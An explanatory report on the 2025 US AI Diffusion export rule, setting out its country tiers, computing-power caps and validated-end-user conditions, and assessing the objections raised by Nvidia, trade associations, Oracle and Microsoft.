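# How Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft opposed the Biden AI Diffusion rule

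## What did the AI Diffusion rule require of chip sellers and cloud companies?

The AI Diffusion rule was a US export regulation on the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Earlier controls had covered China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The new rule applied worldwide and limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy from US suppliers. Much of the technology industry objected, including Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the cloud companies Oracle and Microsoft. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it, according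 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January and was published in the Federal Register on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply and to submit comments, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security standards for data centres. BIS explained that it was putting new worldwide requirements on a fast-developing industry, and that companies needed time to study them and respond. The timetable also left the final decision to the next president. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters she hoped the incoming administration would take full advantage of the 120 days, according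 to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025).

### What the rule was for

The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Chips could still get there through diversion, which happens when exported chips end up with a buyer or in a country that US law bars from having them. Chinese companies could also rent chips located outside China over the internet. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would make it hard for rivals to evade controls through "smuggling and remote access" (IndustryWeek, *US Announces New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports*). In the official press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), he said the rule also aimed to keep the infrastructure for training the most powerful AI models in the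 United States and closely allied countries, while spreading American AI to the rest of the world under conditions.

Supporters of the rule thought diversion was already happening on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel pointed to Malaysia, which had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, recalled reports of a data centre that Nvidia had inspected once, after which the operators packed up the chips and shipped them out. He said BIS had few people to check such places and no baseline count of where the chips were. Licences and regular reports would supply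 one. Goodrich conceded that nobody outside the supply chain knew what share of the chips going to such countries was meant for China, so this part of the case rested on striking examples and a suspicious pattern of sales.

The argument for keeping data centres in the United States drew on the history of chipmaking. Goodrich said the US share of semiconductor manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% after Asian governments paid companies to build factories there. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had the money to do the same with AI data centres. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the think tank IAPS, gave a more general reason. It argued that because every major AI company is short of computing power, controlling chips is the most promising way to steer AI towards the United States and its allies. Anthropic, the developer of the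 Claude models, made a similar argument in a written submission, saying the framework could "solidify and grow" the American lead.

### A licence for the whole world, and three tiers

By default, the rule required a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to any country (BIS, 2025). This included chips made abroad with US technology, such as Nvidia's, which are mostly made in Taiwan. The requirement didn't cover gaming chips or the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China. BIS also made exceptions that were more generous for some countries than others, and lawyers and journalists soon sorted the countries into three tiers.

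Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies and partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Companies in Tier 1 could buy chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate promising not to pass them on. Both the buyer and its parent company had to be based in Tier 1, so the French subsidiary of an Emirati group would not have qualified.

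Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would keep its presumption of denial for applications to send chips there. The remaining countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2.

The rule also required a licence to export model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, if the model was closed and had been trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies from the United States and Tier 1 countries could send such weights to secure facilities outside Tier 3 without a licence. Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt.

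### Getting chips into a Tier 2 country

BIS measured the Tier 2 limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI training chip at the time, can do about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) gives the same figure, taken from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

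Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards any national total. Each buyer, counted together with its parent company, could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way. That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. At around $30,000 a chip, the price mentioned in the ChinaTalk discussion, they would cost about $50 million, which fits the White House's description of "tens of millions of dollars" of chips for each buyer.

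For anything larger, the seller could apply for an ordinary licence, and sales under these licences counted towards the country cap. BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP per Tier 2 country for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap, then refuse further applications. All buyers under ordinary licences shared their country's cap, so one large project could use up most of it. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances could have its cap raised to up to double, or about 99,800 H100s. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count. The cap measured computing power, so a chip twice as fast as the H100 would have counted as two H100s.

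The cap of 50,000 chips would have let every Tier 2 country build a machine in the class of the fastest supercomputer in the United States. Goodrich noted that this supercomputer, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 44,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI). But a country under the basic cap could not have used ordinary licences to match the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI was already working with.

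Companies that wanted to build at that scale needed BIS to vet them in advance as validated end users. A company from a Tier 2 country could become a National Validated End User, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country in which it wanted to build. Its allowance in each country would rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. Companies from the United States and Tier 1 could apply to become a Universal Validated End User (UVEU), which let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single authorisation. Chips for either kind of company did not count against the country caps, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

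### The limits on a UVEU

A UVEU's limits were percentages of all the advanced AI computing power that it, its parent and its subsidiaries owned, rather than a fixed number of chips. It could place at most 25% of that power outside the United States and Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A UVEU headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least 50% in the country.

A US cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would need at least four such countries to use its whole Tier 2 share. A company with 100,000 chips could place no more than 7,000 in a single Tier 2 country. Because the limits were percentages, a large company could build far bigger clusters abroad than a small one, and both could build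 more abroad as they added chips at home.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought in the ChinaTalk discussion that the limits were looser than the existing distribution of AI computing power. He said more than 75% of it was probably already in the United States and Tier 1, with well over half in the United States alone. On that view, the percentages were meant to preserve the existing distribution. But he was describing the whole industry, and the rule applied to each company separately.

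A company with UVEU status had to run its data centres to the standards of FedRAMP High, the US government's security baseline for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. BIS also banned windows in the server core. The company had to vet staff, end any dependence on Tier 3 suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and tell BIS twice a year how many chips it had at each facility. It also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data centre in a new location.

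The rule did more against smuggling than against remote use, and its conditions on renting out computing power were narrower than Sullivan's remark about remote access might suggest. A UVEU needed permission to train a controlled model for a customer from outside the United States and Tier 1. It did not need permission to train a model below the control threshold for such a customer, or to rent the customer chips to run a finished model.

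### From the leaked draft to the final text

Companies had seen much of this before the announcement because a draft dated 10 December 2024 leaked. Transformer described the draft's numbers. In two blog posts, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, added details from the versions he had seen. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) lists the favoured countries, and *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) gives the delay before the rule would apply.

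| | Drafts, December 2024 to early January 2025 | Final rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured countries besides the United States | 20 | 18 (without Poland and Switzerland) |
| Country cap | 507 million TPP in 2025 (about 32,000 H100s), rising to 1,020 million by 2027 (about 64,400) | 790 million TPP for 2025–27 (about 49,900 H100s) |
| UVEU: most computing power in one Tier 2 country | 10% | 7% |
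| UVEU: most computing power outside the United States and Tier 1 | 25% | 25% |
| US-headquartered UVEU: least computing power in the United States | 50% | 50% |
| Delay before compliance | 60 days, according to Glueck | 120 days |

Only some of the changes favoured industry. Sellers got a higher country cap at the start but a lower one by 2027, unless the government concerned gave assurances. Cloud companies got a stricter limit for each country. Poland and Switzerland dropped into Tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that Poland, which is on NATO's eastern flank, and the Baltic states would feel "bitterly" slighted.

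The longer timetable was the clearest concession. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, told Breaking Defense that, as he understood it, the government had lengthened the comment period because of industry's concerns. His account is second-hand, but it fits the timing. Glueck complained about the 60-day period on 5 January, and eight days later it was 120 days.

### Chip sellers and cloud companies

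The rule mainly restricted whom Nvidia could sell to. For every large sale to a Tier 2 country, the company would have needed either a buyer with validated status or room under the country's cap. Some of the blocked demand would presumably have moved to data centres in the United States and Europe, but Patel doubted that all of it could, because data centres there were already short of space.

Oracle and Microsoft were in a different position because they buy chips and install them in their own data centres in many countries, so their exports are often shipments to themselves. Under the older controls, Microsoft needed a licence for each shipment to its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. As a UVEU, it could have replaced those licences with one authorisation, and Heim expected the rule to make things easier for the large cloud companies. In exchange, they would have had to accept the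 percentage limits and open their foreign operations to BIS scrutiny.

Goodrich expected the rule to affect the two companies differently. He thought it would hurt Oracle, which builds controlled chips into systems and sells them as part of a package, about as much as the chip makers. The largest cloud companies might even gain, because they had the lawyers and security certificates needed to obtain UVEU status, while smaller foreign rivals would struggle to get it. But the 7% limit could still constrain a large company that had put much of its expansion into a single Tier 2 country, such as Malaysia.

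## What did Nvidia and the trade associations object to?

Nvidia and nine trade associations objected that the government had written the rule without consulting them, that it covered ordinary commercial computing, and that it would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. They began objecting in December 2024, while the rule was still a draft, and continued until a month before companies had to comply.

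### The campaign from December to April

On 20 December 2024, five associations wrote to Jeffrey Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan. They warned that country caps could drive buyers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East towards suppliers linked to the Chinese state (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). They also complained that officials had not properly consulted companies, and doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

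On 7 January Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He criticised the administration's "insistence" on publishing the rule in Biden's last days, according to the Reuters report *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* (Freifeld, 2025). He asked her to issue it as a proposed rule, which would have had no legal force until BIS considered comments and issued a final version. Two days later Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, urged Biden not to "preempt incoming President Trump", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech*.

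Finkle published a longer attack on the Nvidia blog on 13 January, the day of the announcement. He called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would put officials in control of how American companies design and sell chips, computers and even software. He wrote that it would do nothing for US security, despite being presented as a measure against China. He credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI and looked forward to a return to its policies. This was unusual for Nvidia, which had long been reluctant to take sides in Washington and had often left policy arguments to trade associations, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*.

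John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), was more restrained. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), he regretted that the government had "rushed out the door" such a large change days before a new president took office, and he offered to help find another approach. Six associations also wrote to Biden that day, asking him to stop issuing last-minute rules on AI and chips (National Foreign Trade Council, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). BIS published another chip rule two days later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

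With a week of Biden's term left, trade associations also appealed to the incoming Trump administration. ITI urged it to withdraw the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the new officials to review "both the substance and process" (CCIA, 2025).

| Association | Represents | Signed 20 December letter | Signed 13 January letter |
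|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) | Chip companies with 99% of US industry revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Computer, communications and internet companies | Yes | No |
| TechNet | Technology companies | Yes | No |
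| Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) | Software and information companies | Yes | No |
| National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) | US manufacturers | No | Yes |
| National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) | Companies that trade abroad | No | Yes |
| SEMI | Suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, and chip makers | No | Yes |
| Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council (STLC) | Semiconductor companies | No | Yes |

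The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) submitted comments on 15 April 2025, calling for "a significant rethink" and quoting Trump's executive order on American AI dominance. The comment period ended on the day companies had to start complying, so SIA filed 30 days early to give Trump's officials time to change course. The public docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows 67 comments on the rule.

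### Had the government consulted industry?

The government and industry disagreed about how much officials had privately consulted companies before issuing the rule. Raimondo told reporters that her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers, and Sullivan said agencies had met several times over eight months and considered companies' views each time, Export Compliance Daily reported. Neuffer said there had been no "meaningful input from industry".

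Both accounts could be true if officials listened to companies without showing them a draft. In the rule's preamble, BIS describes a year of work with the Defense, Energy and State departments, the intelligence agencies and unnamed technical experts, but does not mention any company or trade association. By April, SIA was complaining that there had been no "formal industry consultation", a narrower complaint than Neuffer's.

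The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose export controls without proposing them first. The Act also weakens Finkle's complaint that the rule had not gone through "proper legislative review", because Congress had already given BIS the power to write the rule.

The five associations also objected that, as they understood it, the government had classed the rule as "not economically significant". The threshold for "economically significant" was $200 million. At around $30,000 per H100, a single country's cap was worth about $1.5 billion in chips, so blocking a small part of the trade the rule covered would have put it over the threshold. In the final text, BIS called the rule a "significant regulatory action", a broader category that does not depend only on cost. BIS estimated that companies would have to make 800 more filings, but did not estimate lost sales.

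The associations were therefore probably right about the rule's economic impact. They also wrote that the higher class would have required public participation, but the 2018 law exempted the rule from that requirement whatever its class. The higher class would have required a fuller analysis of costs and benefits.

The officials' main answer was the 120-day comment period. The six associations did not mention it when they complained to Biden about rules requiring "immediate compliance". A chip rule from December did require that, but this one did not. Still, BIS would have had no time to act on the last comments before compliance began.

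On the press call, one official gave reporters, including Export Compliance Daily's, two reasons for not waiting. American AI models were only an estimated six to 18 months ahead of China's, and a delay would have let buyers, including Chinese ones, stockpile chips. The Chinese technology company Huawei had done this before earlier controls took effect. The 120 days also gave buyers time to stockpile, but BIS limited this by counting exports from 13 January towards the country caps.

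The final rule also addressed one practical objection from December, when the five associations feared that each exporter would have to add up worldwide sales, including its competitors'. BIS would instead track and publish the country totals, and a buyer using the small-order exception would certify how much it had already received. Doubts about staffing remained. An official said BIS had enough resources to enforce the rule but could use more, and in April SIA pointed out that the government was cutting jobs.

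### Did the rule cover gaming PCs?

Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". He had some basis for this, since the controlled category included any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card it was selling at the time, has a TPP of about 5,285, calculated by multiplying its roughly 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second by 8 (660.6 × 8).

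Finkle's claim was misleading, because a shop in India or Brazil could have gone on importing gaming PCs without a licence. BIS took an exception that already existed for some countries and extended it to the rest of the world. It covered chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which companies could send anywhere without a licence except to Macau, countries under US arms embargoes, and companies based in those places. Raimondo also told reporters that the rule would not affect gaming chips (Stoddart, 2025, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, ABC News).

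SIA repeated the claim about consumer products in April, but its argument about ordinary business computing was better. The threshold was less than a third of the H100's TPP, so it also covered older and weaker data-centre chips. The licence requirement applied whether the buyer wanted to train a leading AI model or run a company's software. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, pointed out that data-centre chips also have many uses outside AI, including analysing large datasets and generating graphics.

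Raimondo said she wanted "ordinary commercial business in AI to continue uninterrupted", according to The Washington Times (2025). The small-order exception was meant to ensure this. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to qualify. However, a few huge orders can account for most of the chips.

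The small-order exception also did not cover sales through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that manufacturers usually know, because they need details of a data centre's network and power supply to provide the right equipment. It also expected the exception's yearly limit to become outdated. Some members' products had become almost four times as powerful in two years, and another fourfold increase would reduce the limit from about 1,700 chips to about 425 for the same total computing power. BIS scheduled the allowance for a National Validated End User to rise eightfold by 2027 but kept the small-order limit fixed.

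### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

In its April comments, SIA argued that the caps would lead customers in Tier 2 countries to choose other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure products. Over time, SIA said, those customers would redesign their systems to do without American chips. Brookings made a similar argument from outside the industry. It expected countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains that did not depend on the United States, and to build closer technology ties with China.

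SIA cited news reports about Alibaba Cloud's expansion abroad and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt. The reports show Chinese companies selling cloud services and AI models in other countries, but they are weak evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips. The report on Egypt dates from May 2024, months before the rule.

Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The company planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg story, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, so Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. Even if Huawei had exported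 all of it, this would have matched the caps of fewer than four of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries.

Huawei probably exported few of these chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who led BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China.

Chinese supply still looks small in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. If that forecast was right, output could rise quickly once Huawei can get enough memory.

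Huawei's sales are growing, and it expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. But its home market is growing too. The article cites a forecast that Chinese demand for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, with domestic suppliers meeting about half of it.

The industry's prediction was never directly tested, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule before the caps took effect. A large switch to Huawei in 2025 or 2026 looks implausible given China's limited chip output. Customers in capped countries would also have had other options, for example renting computing power from a UVEU. The longer-term argument is harder to dismiss, since customers who expected shortages of American chips might have started preparing for Chinese ones years before Huawei could supply them in bulk.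 SIA asked that future controls rest on "a verifiable assessment" of whether comparable foreign products were available in sufficient quantities. That is a sensible test, but SIA gave no figures for Chinese chip production in its comments.

### SIA's technical objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. The basic cap of about 49,900 H100s would have allowed one chip for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. Equal caps made little sense as a way to share out computing power, but BIS's purpose was to limit large clusters outside its supervision, and a cluster of a given size can train the same model in either country. Larger countries could also get more chips through National Validated End Users, because each of these companies had its own allowance and BIS set no limit on how many could operate in one country.

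SIA also warned that a single hyperscaler, or very large cloud company, could use up a country's whole cap. Companies would have a reason to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors. As precautions, BIS required applicants to have a purchase order or a firm contract, and licences would normally expire after a year. The risk came from hyperscalers without UVEU status, since those with it would not have used the cap at all.

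SIA said UVEU status appeared designed to create "a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. BIS did not limit the number of UVEUs, but Goodrich had also expected smaller rivals to struggle to qualify. Brookings expected the companies that qualified to use their close relationship with regulators to protect their position. It also thought each would concentrate on three large markets, since three countries at 7% each would use 21 of the 25 percentage points available.

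CCIA, by contrast, had objected in January to the "stringent requirements" on American cloud companies. The two complaints are compatible, because strict requirements can burden every cloud company and still favour the largest. They also fit the associations' memberships. SIA's members sell chips to cloud companies of all sizes, while CCIA represents internet companies that would have had to meet the requirements.

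SIA wanted BIS to use the country groups already in its export regulations instead of new tiers. It complained that "more than twenty NATO allies" were in Tier 2. The correct number was 19, because Tier 1 included 12 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States. BIS had said that Tier 1 countries had measures against diversion and an industry likely to use AI in the allies' common interest. It did not explain why countries such as Poland and Czechia did not qualify.

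SIA's most complicated objection concerned chips that cross borders during manufacturing. A factory in one country may produce a silicon wafer, and a company in another may package and test the chips cut from it. In its rule of 15 January, BIS presumed that certain advanced chips leaving these plants were data-centre chips unless the company could show otherwise, according to *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. SIA argued that the same chips would then count towards one country's cap after another. In a hypothetical example in an annex, chips with 0.9 million TPP counted as 2.7 million in total, as they would if three countries each counted them once. A country with a large packaging industry could reach its cap without gaining any usable computing power.

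BIS had made an exception for this kind of trade, so shipments to private companies for developing, producing or storing chips did not count towards the caps. The tripling in SIA's example would have affected only shipments that did not qualify for the exception. SIA did not explain in its example why the exception would not apply, but it argued elsewhere in its comments that the exception was too narrow because it left out repair and refurbishment. BIS also amended two of the new exceptions in the 15 January rule, which makes it harder to tell how many shipments would have qualified.

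SIA noted that companies can use AI computing power without having the chips themselves, and that chip makers cannot control this. Any attempt to restrict such use would have mainly burdened the cloud companies.

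## Why did Oracle want the rule scrapped and Microsoft want it revised?

Oracle and Microsoft both objected to limits on how many chips they could install abroad, but Oracle also rejected the security conditions that came with UVEU status, which Microsoft wanted to keep. Oracle therefore asked the government to withdraw the rule and start again, while Microsoft asked for a revision. Outside analysts estimated that the limits would have constrained Oracle much more than Microsoft. This may help explain the difference, though neither company gave that as its reason.

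### Oracle's three posts

Ken Glueck, the Oracle executive who had described the leaked drafts, made the company's case in three blog posts. In the first, on 19 December 2024, he called country quotas the worst idea in the draft, because they were based on the assumption that buyers had no alternative to American chips. He compared AI chips with telecoms equipment, where Huawei had won a dominant share of the world market with cheap, subsidised products. He wanted American companies to "flood the zone" before Chinese suppliers could do the same in AI.

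By 5 January Glueck's main complaint was that BIS would be regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing worldwide for the first time. He saw no threat to national security in uses such as banks detecting fraud with GPUs or software companies running AI agents on them. He also raised practical questions, such as how the rule would apply to data centres that one company owns and another manages. BIS later said that in such cases the owner of the chips should apply for validated status, and might need written assurances from the other companies involved.

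The third post, on 4 February, dealt with the UVEU percentages and DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model in January. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) argued that a given number of chips in a foreign country is either a problem or not, yet a company could send more chips there simply by installing more in the United States. He was right about how the limits worked. Under BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, the part of the rule that set them, every controlled chip a company owned counted towards its total, regardless of use. But BIS also wanted to keep most AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and a percentage suits that aim better than a fixed number.

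Glueck accepted some export controls. In January he said the United States had to control two uses of AI abroad: designing weapons of mass destruction, and developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. In February he backed using "all levers of national power" to keep American GPUs from China. He wanted officials to find out where the largest clusters were, who controlled them and who their customers were, and then regulate only those clusters. The rule's licences and reports would have supplied much of that information, though from many more companies than he thought necessary.

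Finally, he asked the government to pull the rule entirely and publish a proposed rule, with "meaningful engagement with industry". He wrote that no AI crisis was so urgent that it "can't wait 90 days".

### Could more weak chips replace fewer strong ones?

Glueck's argument about Chinese competition rested on what he called "Mario's Law", after the video game character. AI work can be split across many GPUs, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A country that had reached its cap on American chips could therefore make up the difference with a larger number of weaker chips from Huawei.

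This is only partly true. A country would have needed about 83,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match its basic cap, and Huawei's entire 2025 output would have been enough for only three countries. A larger cluster also needs more electricity and networking equipment, and its chips spend more time exchanging data. Glueck expected Chinese subsidies to cover the extra cost, but subsidies could not quickly increase the number of chips Huawei was able to make.

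Mario's Law also supports parts of the rule. If many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones, BIS had good reason to count total computing power rather than the number of chips, and to control older data-centre chips as well as the latest ones.

Glueck saw DeepSeek's R1 as confirmation of Mario's Law, because early reports indicated that the company had trained it on less powerful GPUs. But those reports also credited an improved training method, which reduces the computing power a model needs. Mario's Law is about getting the same computing power from more chips, so better methods are a separate problem for export controls. Nover's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far?* reports that Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the controls assume that better algorithms cannot substitute for computing power. The evidence from DeepSeek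 was also uncertain. US officials were investigating whether it had used restricted chips, and Glueck suspected that the company had not disclosed everything behind its success.

### Did the rule shrink the market by 80%?

In his January post, Glueck wrote that the rule had shrunk the global chip market for US firms by 80%. His footnote links to a Wall Street Journal article and gives no calculation. The figure is close to the share of countries in Tier 2, about 77% by the counts in his February post, but he did not say he had calculated it that way. The share of countries is also a poor measure of market share, because countries differ enormously in how many chips they buy.

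The available estimates suggest a much smaller effect. Most existing and planned AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and Tier 1, according to the SemiAnalysis analysis *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Lennart Heim of RAND had estimated that more than 75% of existing computing power was there. If sales followed the same pattern, US firms would have lost at most a quarter of their market even if they had sold nothing elsewhere, and the rule still allowed large sales to Tier 2.

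Existing capacity is an imperfect guide to future sales because Tier 2 countries planned to add a lot more. Still, Patel and colleagues thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies could build in Tier 1 countries instead or leave foreign projects to the large US cloud companies. But they expected a large medium-term effect on Nvidia, because the rule would make its GPUs harder for Chinese companies to get.

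### Did 143 countries become three and a half?

In his February post, Glueck divided a UVEU's 25% limit for all Tier 2 countries by its 7% limit for any one of them, got 3.57, and wrote that the limits effectively shrank 143 countries to three and a half.

The division gives the minimum number of countries a company would have needed to use its whole Tier 2 share, not the maximum, because the rule did not require it to put the full 7% in each country. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put 25,000 in each of ten countries, or about 1,750 in each of the 143. Each UVEU also had its own limits, so different companies could have chosen different countries.

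Companies might still have chosen only a few countries, as Brookings expected, because large data centres are often more economical than many small ones. Glueck may have been right that most countries would get no GPUs from American companies operating as UVEUs, but many small countries would probably not have attracted a large AI data centre without the rule either. Companies in those countries could also have bought chips through small orders or under the country cap.

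He added that Tier 1 countries would have to compete for whatever share a UVEU had left. He overlooked the fact that companies based in those countries could buy chips for themselves without a licence.

### Could a foreign data centre meet the security standard?

Glueck also wrote that "zero" data centres abroad complied with FedRAMP High, because one of its controls requires a location in the United States or under US jurisdiction. He described the control correctly. FedRAMP's template for cloud companies applies the restriction to all high-impact data, systems and services. If BIS had imposed it on UVEUs, they could not have opened a qualifying data centre in India or Poland.

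The rule's wording makes that reading unlikely. BIS asked for security "consistent with" the requirements of FedRAMP High, but did not require a FedRAMP authorisation for each site. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it allowed companies to store the weights of advanced AI models at facilities abroad that met the requirements in the same security paragraph. No facility abroad could have met those requirements if they included a US location.

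Still, BIS could have been clearer. It did not exempt companies from the location control in that paragraph, and its published answers to questions referred only to "compliance with FedRAMP High". The 2026 version of the control, in FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition*, applies to federal customer data, which a commercial data centre in Warsaw would have little reason to hold.

Glueck's complaint about cost was stronger, because companies would have had to bring commercial data centres up to a standard designed for government data. Each site would have needed a yearly outside assessment and either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.

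### What Microsoft asked for

In a post on 27 February 2025 titled *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an end to the rule's quantitative caps. But he praised its security requirements, which he said would help prevent chips from reaching China.

| Issue | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip numbers | Opposed them | Remove them |
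| Country tiers | Tier 1 too small, Tier 2 too large | Move friendly countries out of Tier 2 |
| Security standards for data centres | Opposed FedRAMP High as a condition | Keep them |
| Restrictions on how customers use AI | Target weapons, frontier models and other high-risk uses | Keep them |
| Diversion | Called the concern "unfounded" | Strengthen safeguards and enforcement |
| Next step | Withdraw the rule and publish a new proposal for comment | Simplify and revise the rule |

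Smith's main argument was that customers in Tier 2 countries would turn to China because they worried about being unable to buy enough computing power in future. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. He said the company could keep investing at that level only if it could also sell its services abroad, which required data centres close to foreign customers.

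Smith also tied the issue to Trump's trade policy. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centres in Poland, which would use electrical generators made in Indiana. The example is weaker than it looks because the expansion was worth less than 1% of Microsoft's planned spending for the year, while 7% would have been $5.6 billion. If computing power roughly follows spending, this project alone would not have brought Microsoft near the 7% limit. Smith had a stronger argument that Polish leaders could not be sure of buying more American chips later.

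Microsoft belonged to ITI, which had urged the incoming administration in January to withdraw the rule, but it does not appear to have taken its own public position then. Nover wrote that Microsoft had "waited until now" to object, whereas Nvidia had criticised the rule immediately. On that evidence, Microsoft had been publicly silent about the rule before criticising it, and had not endorsed it. By the time Microsoft objected, a revision was a realistic request, as GeekWire cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration was already considering changes.

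### What the two companies stood to lose

Patel and colleagues estimated from their own tracking of data centres that planned investments in Malaysia would put Microsoft "right up against the line". They described Oracle as "way over the limitations". They expected the major US hyperscalers to keep well over half of their computing power in the United States, and safely more than 75% in the United States and Tier 1 combined. Microsoft's difficulty was therefore probably the 7% limit for a single country.

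The same limit would have been tighter for Oracle, which had a much smaller cloud business. To put 100,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country, a company would have needed about 1.43 million in total. Oracle was a partner in Stargate, a plan for very large American data centres that Glueck mentioned in February. Any chips Oracle owned there would have raised its allowance abroad.

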